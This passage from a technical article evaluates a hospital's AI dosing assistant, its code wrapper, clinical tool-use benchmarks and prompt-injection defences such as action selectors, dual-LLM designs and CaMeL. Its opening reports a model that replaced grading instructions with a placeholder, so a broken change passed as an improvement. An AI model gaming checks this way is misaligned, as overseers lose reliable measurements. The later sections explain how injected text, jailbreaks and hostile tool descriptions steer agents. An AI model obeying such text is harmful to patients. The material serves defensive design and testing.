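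Wahi also warns that deterministic checks are "only as good as their enumeration", and one incident shows how a check can hide a failure. A model had replaced the grading instructions with a placeholder, so the grader's output no longer contained any scores. The code that read the output filled in a default of 3 out of 5. Because 3 was close to the average human score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken instructions as an improvement. A dosing tool that silently assumed 70 kg for a missing weight would hide the failure in a similar way, because every call would succeed and most of the doses would look reasonable.

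Across about 50 rounds, Wahi's safeguards rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of them had passed all the mechanical checks and a model's review, but made the results worse once they went in. One cut the pass rate on a set of test cases from 88.9% to 33.3%. The team discovered the damage only by running the changed system on cases with known answers.

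## Measuring how often the model makes a wrong permitted choice

Cases with known answers are also the only way to measure how often the model makes a wrong permitted choice, meaning a tool call that passes every check in the wrapper but is clinically wrong. The wrapper's guarantee holds for any model, but this error rate depends on the model, the tools, the lists and the way doctors phrase their requests. Failure rates in the main published tests range from about 1% to more than 50%, and none used a wrapper as strict as the dosing assistant's.

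### What to count

A tester should count five things separately:

| Measure | How to count it | Example of an error in the dosing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Tool selection | Share of requests where the model calls the right tool | The doctor asks for a dose and the model fetches the creatinine |
| Argument accuracy | Share of calls to the right tool that have the right values | The model picks enoxaparin for prevention when the patient has a clot |
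| Omitted calls | Share of necessary calls that the model never makes | The doctor asks for the latest creatinine and a dose, and the model only looks up the dose |
| Referral | Missed referrals and needless ones, each as its own figure | The doctor mentions falling platelets and the model looks up a dose anyway |
| Final message | Share of messages that correctly answer the doctor's question | The dose is right but the explanation is wrong |

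A single end score doesn't show which kinds of errors the assistant makes. Suppose two versions of the assistant each handle 940 of 1,000 test requests correctly, so both score 94%. One version's 60 errors all confuse preventing a clot with treating one, so 60 patients could get the wrong dose. The other version sends 60 simple requests to the pharmacist unnecessarily, which wastes time but harms few people.

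An end score can also count a lucky result as a success. If a model selects last year's creatinine for a patient whose kidneys were healthy then and are healthy now, the dose is still correct. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) cleaned up a widely used set of medical calculation problems and then checked three steps separately: choosing the formula, finding the patient's values and doing the arithmetic. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% under the original scoring to 43.6% under the step-by-step scoring.

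A wrong answer can come from a faulty calculator even when the model correctly picked it, and a score based only on final answers counts this as the model's mistake. In *AgentMD*, a model wrote the calculators from published abstracts, and a manually checked sample of 100 passed 91.6% of its unit tests (tests of single functions).

Few studies separate these errors. *Agentic AI in medicine*, which covers 557 studies, found that researchers assess tool selection, recovery from errors and oversight less consistently than overall accuracy. One exception is the test by Lee and colleagues, which lists the records needed to answer each question, so a tester can see whether an agent failed to find the data or misread it.

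### Calculators and risk scores

The closest published match to the dosing assistant is a study by Goodell and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* (2025). It tested models on clinical calculation tasks and compared the effects of looking up reference text, running code, and calling ready-made calculators for specific tasks. The calculators helped most. According to the review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, agents built on Llama models gave wrong answers 16% of the time with the calculators, down from 88%, and agents built on GPT models 4.8% of the time, down from 64%.

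Developers have since replaced these models, so the percentages are out of date, but the comparison still supports the basic design, in which code calculates and the model only chooses. Even the better agents got about one answer in 21 wrong. Since the calculators did the arithmetic, most of these errors probably came from choosing the wrong calculator or giving it the wrong values, and a wrapper would fail to catch many of those.

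Imrie, Rauba and van der Schaar (2025), in *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models*, tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o as interfaces to risk scores. One version could run QRisk3, a British score for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and search the paper behind the score and the national guideline. Another did the same for a score that estimates stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. They wrote questions a clinician might ask, such as which patients the score suits, what a particular patient's risk is, and how that risk would change if one value changed.

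The cardiovascular systems answered 126 of 127 questions correctly, compared with 44% for GPT-4 and 50% for GPT-4o without tools. The stroke system answered 104 of 106, compared with 75% without tools. These results are good, but the test was fairly easy because each system had only a few tools it could confuse and many questions only required finding a passage in a document. The models without tools had no access to those documents. With one error in 127, the true error rate could also be as high as 3.7% at 95% confidence.

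### Tasks in a simulated patient record

MedAgentBench, released in 2025, contains 300 tasks written by physicians, such as finding a laboratory value or ordering a drug in a simulated FHIR record. According to *Medmarks* (2026), the benchmark's scoring is strict, since an agent gets one attempt and at most eight rounds of interaction, and any invalid action fails the task. The best model at release, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 69.67% of the tasks.

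In that version, agents had to write their own web requests to the record system, and they often got the format wrong. In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues replaced these requests with named tools, added a calculator, and rewrote the prompt. With GPT-4.1, success rose to 91.0%. They made all the changes together, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the tools. They then let the agent keep notes on tasks it had failed, including the correct answers, and success rose to 98.0%.

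Some of the failures that the notes fixed were wrong permitted choices. One task was to check a patient's potassium and, if it was low, order a replacement dose and a blood test for the next morning. The agent sometimes ordered both even when the potassium was normal. Every such order had a valid format, but giving potassium to someone who doesn't need it can disturb the heart's rhythm. A wrapper could prevent this error by permitting the order only when the latest result is below 3.5 mmol/L, since it can check that number in the chart without interpreting what the doctor meant.

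The newest MedAgentBench scores are from July 2026. In *Cura 1T*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) report 94.0% for their company's medical model, 93.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 91.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89.4% for GPT-5.5. The lead over Claude is one task in 300. The company also used its MedAgentBench scores to decide which rounds of training to keep, which favours its own model. The main problem in the model they started from was orders that the record system rejected because of a missing field, a wrong code or contents that did not match the request. A schema check would catch the missing field, but it would accept a wrong code that belongs to another real drug.

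Longer tasks are much harder. *PhysicianBench* has 100 tasks adapted from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. An agent has 14 fixed tools and needs about 27 tool calls per task to read the record, reach a decision, place orders and write a note. The tasks have 670 checkpoints, an average of 6.7 each, and an agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint. In May 2026 the best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46.3% of tasks, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 31.7%. An agent that passed each checkpoint independently 89% of the time would score about the same as GPT-5.5. Stronger models have come out since, so the current best score is probably higher.

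Clinical reasoning accounted for 42.5% of GPT-5.5's failed checkpoints, documentation for 28.1%, placing orders for 19.4% and finding data for 10.0%. The agent rarely reached an outright wrong conclusion and more often left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. When an order was missing, the agent had usually described it correctly in its note but never placed it, so a tester who read only the notes would have missed the omission.

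In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) introduced PhysAssistBench, a benchmark of 324 conversations. In each one, a doctor makes four requests in a row, and the model can use 18 fixed tools to read the record, write to it or question a simulated patient. A second model grades each answer against a checklist, and an answer passes if it meets at least 60% of the items. In English, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 67.7% of individual requests but passed all four in only 23.5% of conversations. With a pass mark of 75%, it passed all four in only 8.0%.

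The doctors in these sessions abbreviate their requests, as does the doctor using the dosing assistant. Du and colleagues tested eight models on both the short requests and fully spelled-out versions. Scores were an average of 5.3 points lower when the short requests used phrases such as "given all this", which refer to the whole conversation so far. In the main test of 14 models, scores on requests to change the record were 87% or higher when the doctor kept the verb, but 55.6% when the doctor dropped it. Without a verb, it is hard for the model to distinguish a request to order a drug from a request to check whether the patient is already taking it.

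PhysAssistBench judges tool use indirectly, by checking the values in the model's answer. Du and colleagues reason that the right values must have come from the right calls, and this scoring also credits a model that finds another valid route. But it can miss an unnecessary or harmful call that leaves the answer unchanged. The benchmark stores the expected calls for each request, so researchers could score tool selection separately. The team did examine calls in one comparison, of requests that Gemini 3.1 Pro passed in Chinese but failed in English. In 23% of these, the model made too few calls in English, skipping record searches it had made in Chinese.

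### Supplying the rule

A model may also choose wrongly because it doesn't know the current rule. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which patients qualify for a funded vaccine or a subsidised drug. Each model answered every question once from memory and once with the relevant clause in the prompt. A program compared the answers with a key.

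Models answering from memory scored from 51.5% (Llama 4 Maverick) to 92.7% (GPT-6 Astra Pro). Supplying the clause raised a model's score by up to 36 points, and every model then scored at least 90% on the questions that allowed the comparison. Of 791 question pairs with an error, 684 (86%) were wrong from memory and right with the clause. This supports keeping rules in tools and tables so the model doesn't have to remember them. These results are a best case, though, because Epstein always supplied the exact clause behind the answer. Nobody tested what happens when the software retrieves an outdated clause or the wrong one.

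Epstein also separated confident errors from refusals to answer, because software can send a refusal to a person. Confident errors ranged from 6.6% to 47.8% of answers. Claude Haiku 5.5 declined to answer 20.4% of the questions, so it made fewer confident errors than ten models with higher accuracy. Epstein separately scored five of the 142 questions, which covered points on which the guideline makes no recommendation, and 82% of the answers to these gave one anyway. The models in the coding test by de Almeida and colleagues also tended to select something rather than nothing.

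### Which results apply to a wrapper

These tests gave the models very different amounts of freedom:

| Test | What the model could do | Best result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodell and colleagues | Call listed calculators and fill in the values | 4.8% wrong | History |
| Imrie and colleagues | Call a few listed tools and write the answer | 126 of 127 right | History |
| MedAgentBench, original | Write its own requests to the record system | 69.67% of tasks | History |
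| MedAgentBench, in *Cura 1T* | Make read and write calls and fill in their contents | 94.0% of tasks | July 2026 |
| *PhysicianBench* | Use 14 listed tools, fill in their contents and write notes | 46.3% of tasks | May 2026 |
| PhysAssistBench | Use 18 listed tools, fill in their contents and write answers | 23.5% of sessions in English, 26.9% in Chinese | 2026 |
| AusClinBench | Answer in a fixed form, without tools | 92.7% from memory | October 2026 |

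Most of these systems had a closed list of tools, but unlike the dosing assistant, none restricted every argument to an approved value. In PhysAssistBench, the model supplies even the patient's identifier with each call. A wrapper would turn some of the errors in these tests, such as malformed orders and invented codes, into retries or referrals. It would not stop an omitted call, a misread request or the choice of a real but wrong drug.

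The dosing assistant's task is also easier because it usually takes one or two calls per request instead of 27 and doesn't include writing a treatment plan. Its error rate should therefore be well below the rates on PhysicianBench, but there is no published figure for the difference.

### The arithmetic of errors

Small error rates add up over several steps, as in the earlier 20-step example. If errors at different steps are independent, a model with 98% accuracy per step gets all of four steps, or all of ten, right with these probabilities:

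0.98⁴ ≈ 0.92 and 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

Errors often aren't independent. One mistake can cause the next. For example, a model that picks the wrong calculator will probably also look for the wrong values. Some cases are hard at every step, for instance because the doctor's message is ambiguous. A model with 98% accuracy at each of ten steps would get all ten right in 98% of cases if its errors always fell on the same cases, and in 80% if no two errors fell on the same case.

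The benchmarks include an example of each pattern. In PhysAssistBench, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 67.7% of single requests. At that rate, four independent requests would all pass 21% of the time (0.677⁴), close to the 23.5% of sessions it completed. In PhysicianBench, GPT-5.5 passed 46.3% of tasks per run. If its runs were independent and the tasks equally hard, it would pass all three runs on about 10% of tasks, but it did so on 28%. GPT-5.5 tends to succeed repeatedly on some tasks and fail repeatedly on others. Asking a model the same question three times is therefore a weak safety check, because the three answers can agree and all be wrong.

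A test without errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero, as the 300 correct answers from AnemiaCare HD showed. After n independent tests without an error, the largest rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is:

p ≈ 3/n

If the model makes no wrong choices in n tests, the "rule of three" puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate at about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 tests. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a hospital needs about 3,000 tests without an error, or about 4,700 if one error occurs. For an assistant that handles 1,000 requests a month, an error rate of 1% means ten wrong choices a month, and 0.1% means one.

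The rule applies only to requests like those in the test. If 100 of the 3,000 requests are about treating a clot and the model makes no errors, the upper limit on the error rate for those requests is still about 3%. The tests must also be independent. Running 30 cases ten times each produces 300 results, but they are weak evidence of how the model handles other cases.

### A test plan for the dosing assistant

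The hospital needs two sets of cases, one designed to find faults and one to estimate how often they happen. Pharmacists can write the first set around situations where errors are likely. For each case, two of them should independently write down the correct tool, arguments, referral decision and message. Some examples, with the right result for each:

| Request or chart | Right result |
|---|---|
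| Clearance of 29.7 mL/min | Dose from the row for under 30 |
| Creatinine 49 hours old | Referral, no dose |
| No weight from this admission | Referral, no assumed weight |
| "enox, clot, bad kidneys", with a new leg clot in the chart | Treatment entry, or a prompt for the doctor to choose |
| "How do I reverse enox if she bleeds?" | "None of these" |
| A dose request for enalapril, which isn't on the list | "None of these" |
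| "enox to prevent clots, platelets falling since Tuesday" | Referral |

The first three cases mainly test code, so one run after each change is enough. They should cover both sides of every threshold, for example clearances of 29.9 and 30.0, and creatinine results 47 and 49 hours old. The other cases test the model, and a slight change in wording may change its choice, so each case should appear in several versions, with abbreviations, misspellings and missing verbs.

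The tester should also run each version many times, since the same request can produce different calls. If the model gets a case wrong in one run out of ten on average, ten runs have only a 65% chance of showing the error, and it takes 29 runs to reach 95%. The tester should report the number of cases that failed at least once as well as the average failure rate, because one dangerous case can fail often without changing the average much.

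The second set should be a random sample of real requests. The assistant can process them without showing doctors the results, while pharmacists judge what it would have done. If each judgement takes two minutes, 3,000 requests take 100 hours, which a hospital can spread over several months. It can start using the assistant with a small group once the results support a looser limit. The estimate should exclude the difficult cases from the first set, because they would make the error rate look higher than it is on the ward.

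The hospital should set a separate limit for each of the five measures before it sees any results. Epstein reports raising the pass mark in AusClinBench from 90% to 95% after seeing earlier scores. The change did not decide the result, because the best model's 95% confidence interval (87.1% to 96.0%) included both marks. At that model's accuracy, Epstein would have needed about 350 questions to show that it was below 95%.

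The answer key also needs checking. One AusClinBench answer came from a 2017 article that a 2020 guideline had replaced, so the 19 of 28 models that gave the current rule lost the point. A pharmacist who updates the dose table must also update the test answers. Some cases should stay hidden from the developers, who could otherwise adjust the prompt to pass those particular cases.

After any change to the model, the prompt, a tool, a list or the decoding software, the hospital should run the whole first set again, because even a small improvement can break something else. *PatientFlowSynth* (2026), a test of agents that search patient charts, scores wrong answers, poor citations and incomplete searches separately. When its developers added guidance on how to interpret the status of a hospital visit, more tasks passed in full, but the models became worse at recognising when the chart held too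 little evidence. The same thing happened when they repeated the experiment with two other models.

The tester should compare old and new results case by case. An update that fixes 30 cases and breaks 10 raises the number of correct cases by 20, but the 10 new failures may include a doubled dose. Adding a drug to the list can also change the model's choices for drugs already on it, especially if the names look alike.

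### Whether doctors catch the remaining errors

Developers often rely on a person to catch the software's errors. For example, *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026) reports 77% correct answers for its best system and presents it as a step towards tools that a human must verify. But people tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when they have the information to see that it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias.

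In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell and colleagues had 120 medical students prescribe drugs in a simulated ordering system that sometimes gave warnings. Correct warnings helped the students avoid errors. But when the system failed to warn about a dangerous prescription, the students missed more errors than they did with no warning system. Many also obeyed false warnings.

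Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

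Doctors trained to use AI can also be misled by its errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the other group.

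None of these studies tested a dosing wrapper, and participants may have been less careful than they would be with a real patient. Still, it would be unwise to assume that doctors will catch nearly all the errors. If the model is wrong in 1% of 1,000 monthly requests and doctors notice half the errors, they still miss five wrong doses a month.

Some errors are also easier to notice than others. A doctor who is treating a clot has a fair chance of noticing the mistake when the screen shows "Enoxaparin to prevent clots". But if the model fails to refer a patient whose platelets are falling, the screen shows a correct dose and no sign that anything is missing.

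If the chart or the message leaves the indication unclear, the assistant can have the doctor choose between "prevent" and "treat" before it shows any dose. This requires a decision, whereas clicking "confirm" soon becomes a habit. The hospital can then test the doctors and the software together by planting wrong answers in simulated cases and counting how many the doctors catch. The result will probably be too optimistic, because a planted error every few cases keeps doctors alert, while on the ward they may see hundreds of correct doses before a wrong one.

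## Which attacks the wrapper stops and which remain

An error rate measured on ordinary requests is a poor guide to the error rate under attack. A model that picks the wrong drug entry once in a hundred requests may do so every time a patient's chart contains text written to mislead the model.

### Two ways to mislead the model

In a jailbreak, the user talks the model out of its instructions, for example by presenting a forbidden request as fiction or teaching. In a prompt injection, the model treats text in a document as an instruction and follows it. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* that such text could reach a hospital's model through imported clinical notes and outside documents. A patient's message or a retrieved web page could also carry it. Some papers also use "prompt injection" for overrides that the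 user types.

Injection is the more serious threat to the dosing assistant. The doctor wants a correct dose and can already open the chart, so has little to gain from an attack. Someone who writes a referral letter can attempt one without a hospital account, and even a well-meaning doctor may paste in hostile text without noticing it. With a chatbot for patients, the developer can't trust the user either.

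Prompt injection works because the software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the document into one sequence of tokens. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) writes that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model obey one part of that sequence and treat another part only as data. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) reports unsafe recommendations in 102 of 108 injection trials (94.4%), which used simulated patient dialogues with three small commercial models. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from a large commercial product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, where a crafted email could expose private data without any action by the user through a flaw called EchoLeak, which has since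 been patched.

### What a persuaded model can do

Even if an attacker chooses every token the model generates, the wrapper's guarantee still holds because it does not depend on the model's behavior. The attacker can at most choose from the permitted set.

In the dosing assistant, that set contains about 400 dose lookups, `fetch_creatinine`, `refer_to_pharmacist` and "none of these". The attacker can't order a drug or change the dose table. The attacker also can't reach another patient's chart, because the wrapper takes the patient's identity from the session. But the attacker can still make the model choose the treatment entry for a patient who needs prevention, so the screen shows 60 mg instead of 30 mg.

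A developer can use the same assumption to review a design by asking, for each permitted call, what would happen if an attacker made it at the worst possible moment. Adding a `place_order` tool for the same drugs would add 400 orders to the attacker's options, and the model's accuracy on ordinary requests would not make those orders safer.

A jailbreak gains even less. If a doctor persuades the model to ignore the rule about dialysis, the lookup still fails, because code has removed that lookup from the permitted set. In the experiment by Weissman and colleagues, a plea from a "desperate intern" often got the model to give advice that the prompt had forbidden. With a wrapper and a fixed template, the same plea could at most produce a row of the dose table. But if the model writes the reply itself, the jailbreak works as well as before, because the model doesn't need a tool to give advice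 in text.

Many products try to detect hostile text before the model reads it. Goh and colleagues recommend this screening, and also recommend checking that each tool call is within the model's permissions and requiring a clinician to approve high-impact actions. Screening will stop some attacks, but Willison argues that a detector that catches 99% of them is still a security failure, because attackers look for the other 1%. The permission check limits the damage when the detector misses an attack.

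### The action-selector pattern

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the rule that untrusted text must not be able to trigger any harmful action once a model has read it. The paper describes six designs that follow this rule to different degrees.

The strictest pattern is the action selector. The model translates a request into one or more predefined calls, and code runs them. The results never go back to the model, so hostile text in them can't influence it. The dosing assistant in its basic form is an action selector. Its model reads the doctor's sentence and the tool descriptions, while the chart goes only to code and the dose only to a template. The retry message names a faulty field and contains nothing from the chart, so it doesn't break the pattern.

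This pattern prevents the model from responding to what the tools find. When Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply it to an assistant that searches a user's files, most of the work shifts to writing the predefined commands, and the assistant loses most of the flexible searching that a model is good at. The dosing assistant can no longer interpret "enox, clot, bad kidneys" by reading yesterday's note about a new leg clot, so it has to ask the doctor to choose between prevention and treatment. It also can't find a weight that a nurse recorded only in free text, or explain why today's dose differs from yesterday's.

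Coded data can safely restore part of this. If the chart has a diagnosis code for a leg clot, the wrapper can pass the model a fixed phrase for that code. The phrase comes from the hospital's own list, so nobody can hide an instruction in it. A wrong code could still mislead the model, as it could any other program.

### Patterns that let the model use documents

The other five patterns restore more, and each leaves an attacker something to work with:

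| Pattern | What the model can do | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Plan-then-execute | Fix a list of calls before reading any data, then use results in later calls | Change an argument, such as the body of a message |
| Map-reduce | Read many documents in separate model calls, each returning only a number or a yes or no | Falsify the answer for its own document |
| Dual LLM | Plan with one model while another, without tools, reads the documents | Falsify the value that the second model extracts |
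| Code-then-execute | Write a whole program in advance, with branches and calls to a reading model | Falsify values, which can also decide which branch runs |
| Context minimisation | Word a reply after the software has deleted the user's message | Influence which result the reply describes |

In the dual LLM pattern, a second model reads the nurse's note and returns the patient's weight as a number between 30 and 250, which code passes to `compute_clearance`. Hostile text in the note could make the second model return 80 kg instead of 60, which would put the patient in the next dose band, just as an accidental misreading would. But anyone able to plant that text could have caused the same error by writing a false weight. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make the same point about a file that tricks a model into treating it as an invoice, since the attacker could have supplied a fake invoice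 instead.

Two of the paper's case studies are medical, and both mainly concern hostile users. One is a chatbot that uses medicine leaflets to answer questions and may not legally go beyond what the leaflets say. In the safer design, the model only selects passages and the software displays them word for word. A user can still get the model to omit a passage on contraindications. The developer could prevent this by having code display the contraindications every time.

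The other example is a chatbot that passes a patient's symptoms to a doctor and then explains the doctor's diagnosis. A patient could try to make it attribute something absurd to the doctor. Deleting the patient's message before the model writes the explanation helps, but the model's own summary of the symptoms may still contain hostile text. The strictest version records symptoms in fixed fields with no free text, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say prevents injection through the summary. They expect the chatbot to remain mostly as useful if symptoms fit a rigid format, but symptoms often don't. "Chest pain that eases when I lean forward" suggests inflammation around the heart, and a form that offers only "chest pain" would omit the detail about leaning forward.

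### CaMeL: tracking where each value came from

The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, keeps hostile text away from the model that plans, but an attacker can still change a value that the plan then uses. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) addresses this with a system called CaMeL.

Suppose a doctor asks an assistant to send the discharge summary to the family doctor named in the referral letter. CaMeL's planning model sees only this request and writes a short program, here simplified:

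```
letter  = fetch_referral_letter()
address = reading_model("family doctor's email", letter)
send_summary(to = address)
```

A separate interpreter runs the program. The reading model has no tools, so hostile text in the letter can't start a new action. But the text can make the reading model return the attacker's address, and a plain dual LLM system would then send the summary there.

CaMeL's interpreter attaches labels to every value, which the system calls capabilities. They record where the value came from and who may read it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the general rule for such labels. With T for trusted and U for untrusted, a value computed from both gets the label U:

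T ⊔ U = U

The letter came from outside, so `letter` has the label U, and so does `address`. Before `send_summary` runs, a policy written as ordinary code checks the labels. It might allow the call only if the address is in the hospital's directory of practices, and otherwise block it or ask the doctor. Because the policy checks where the address came from, it doesn't need to recognise hostile text.

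Agents complete fewer tasks with this protection. Most of the figures come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted attacks. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, quote a 67% completion rate from the first version of the CaMeL paper. A revised version gives 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

Later teams measured larger drops in task completion. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two newer models. It completed 67% and 71% of tasks with its policies switched off, but 37.5% with them on. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that an adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks (30%). In October, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, used a different benchmark of industrial tasks. CaMeL lowered completion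 by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

These numbers are hard to compare because the teams used different models, tasks and policies. Small details of the setup also affect the results. For example, CaMeL's planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of each tool's output format. The smaller loss for stronger models suggests that part of the loss comes from weak planning and will shrink as models improve. The part caused by the policies will remain, because some tasks require the agent to act on untrusted data.

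The security results agree much better. None of the 629 attacks in *SecureClaw* succeeded, and neither did any in the 588 attacked runs that Garby and colleagues completed with policies on. With the policies off, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded, so fixing the plan in advance provided most of the protection on this benchmark. In about two thirds of the task and attack combinations, the attacker needed a tool call that the plan would never contain. But AgentDojo's attacks weren't written to defeat CaMeL. An attacker who knew the design would target the values inside the plan, which only the policies protect.

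Kolluri and colleagues argue that task completion alone is an unfair measure, because benchmarks let an undefended agent act freely while real products often ask a person to approve every consequential action. With labels, the software needs approval only for tool calls that break a policy. In their AgentDojo tests, basic label tracking cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering task completion. Their agent, which considers the policies when it plans, cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with an earlier system of the same kind. Fewer requests should also make doctors less likely to approve them out of habit.

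The dosing assistant doesn't need CaMeL as long as its model reads no documents and its tools only display doses. An assistant that reads letters and sends messages probably needs something like it.

### Attacks that remain

An attacker who can't add a call may still steer the system towards a harmful permitted call. In CaMeL, untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs, although every branch was in the plan from the start.

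Tracking the origin of data can't help when the user has told the software to follow instructions in a document. Garby and colleagues built their own agent and attacked it 1,296 times on the banking tasks. Two attacks succeeded, both on a task where the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file. The team could block the attack by forbidding the agent to act on any file, but then legitimate tasks of this kind failed too. A doctor who writes "dose her as the cardiology letter recommends" creates the same problem.

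The main countermeasures are a small permitted set and preconditions in code. For the cardiology letter, the assistant can display the drug, indication and sender, and have the doctor select the drug. Kolluri and colleagues let a user approve a document once instead of each action based on it, so a list of ten tasks needs one approval instead of ten. This saves time, but the doctor has to read the whole document carefully because one approval covers everything in it.

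A series of permitted calls can also produce a forbidden result. In *From Guardrails to Compilers*, Zheng, Chua and colleagues describe an agent that is allowed to read each record separately but combines them in a way the hospital's access policy prohibits. They propose checking the combination before any step runs, but they haven't built the system.

Hostile text may cause the model to skip a needed call, such as a referral or an allergy check, and the wrapper's set of permitted calls can't prevent the omission.

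As with accidental omissions, code should run any step that is always necessary. For agents that write their own plans, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check the plan before any tool runs. Their software turns the program into a map of all its possible paths and compares the map with rules in temporal logic, a notation for the order of events. A rule for the dosing assistant could be:

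A[¬dose_lookup U allergy_check]

Here A means "on every path", ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The rule forbids any dose lookup until the allergy check has run, and rejects a plan that never runs the check. When a plan fails, the checker returns the path that broke the rule, which the model can use to repair the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. The software can also derive rules from the user's request, such as one requiring a particular step. If the request only hints at the need for a step, as when a doctor mentions falling platelets, this helps only if the software detects the hint.

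**Misusing free text.** An assistant can do harm through the text it writes with a permitted tool. Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, imagine a financial firm whose assistant can only read and draft emails for a manager to check. An attacker plants an instruction in a news story, the assistant drafts an email advising a client to transfer money, and the busy manager sends it. The assistant used only permitted tools, and a person approved the email.

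Kumar and Jha think a rule could have prevented this: news may inform a summary but may not produce recommendations. Code can enforce part of that rule by keeping text from the news out of certain fields, but it can't reliably tell whether a sentence is a recommendation. Removing the free text is safer. `refer_to_pharmacist` would then take a reason from a list, and the software would attach the doctor's original message, marked as a quotation. Zheng and colleagues likewise want medical terms tied to standard codes, because a free-text label can carry a prompt injection into later steps.

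Replies also need protection. Tallam and Miller, who work at a security company, point out that CaMeL checks what goes into tools but not what the user reads. They suggest scanning replies for suspicious instructions and links, which helps but depends on recognising the attack. Using a fixed template for replies avoids that dependence. If the model must write some of the reply, the wrapper should at least remove links and invisible characters and show which document each statement came from.

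The model chooses between tools by reading their descriptions, so a hostile description can mislead it before any patient data arrives. Developers who connect tools through the Model Context Protocol often load these descriptions from another company's server, and that company can change them after the hospital has approved the tool.

CaMeL doesn't protect against malicious tool descriptions. Peters-Gill and colleagues treat tool descriptions as trusted inputs that may shape the plan, and Kolluri and colleagues assume that the tools are trustworthy. The hospital should therefore keep its own approved copy of each description and give the model only that copy. If the server offers a different version, the wrapper should disable the tool until someone has reviewed the change. The hospital should control the tool's code in the same way, because a tool with an accurate description can still return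 false data.

Attackers can exploit bugs in the wrapper itself. Garby and colleagues found two flaws in CaMeL's interpreter. Inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text could make the value count as trusted, and the loop for retrying failed programs ran outside the label-tracking part of the system, so information could leak through it. They wrote their own interpreter in the proof language Lean and proved that it doesn't have this class of flaw. A wrapper that only compares a call with a list is much simpler than an interpreter for a programming language, so testers and reviewers have a better chance of finding its bugs.

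Connecting two secure systems can create a new flaw. Peters-Gill and colleagues linked several agents that each ran CaMeL. One agent treated a database entry as untrusted but then included it in a message to another agent, which treated the whole message as an instruction from its user. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and in 0.2% when each agent ran it separately. The rate fell to zero when the team sent instructions and data through separate channels and the interpreter blocked tool output from entering the instructions. A hospital that lets its dosing assistant pass requests to a scheduling assistant needs the same separation.

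The audit log may reveal some of these attacks afterwards, but the doctor may already have acted on the dose.

### Judging a claim that guardrails "cannot be bypassed"

Only code outside the model can support a claim that something cannot happen, so a reviewer should first find out whether the vendor's guardrail is code, a prompt or a second model. The vendor should then state exactly what cannot happen. For example, a reviewer can test the claim "No tool call outside version 12 of this list can run, whatever the model generates." This wording also makes clear that a wrong dose from the list is still possible.

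The best test is for the vendor to replace the model with a small program that sends the wrapper every kind of call an attacker might want, including calls to unlisted tools, calls with other patients' identifiers or extra fields, and calls in the wrong order. If the guarantee is real, the wrapper rejects them all. The test needs no clever attack on the model, and its result stays valid when the vendor changes models. If the vendor says the test makes no sense without the real model, the protection depends on the model's behaviour.

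Attack statistics are weaker evidence. By the rule of three, no successes in 629 attempts puts the success rate below about 0.5%, but only for attacks like those in the test. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in their benchmark without CaMeL, but they warn against taking this as general immunity. Other researchers who adapted their attacks to the target had some success against every leading model they tested. A vendor should say whether its testers knew how the defence worked and could change their attacks after each failure.

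The reviewer should also ask for security and task-completion results from the same configuration. CaMeL blocked every attack with its policies on and completed about 70% of banking tasks with them off, but no version did both.

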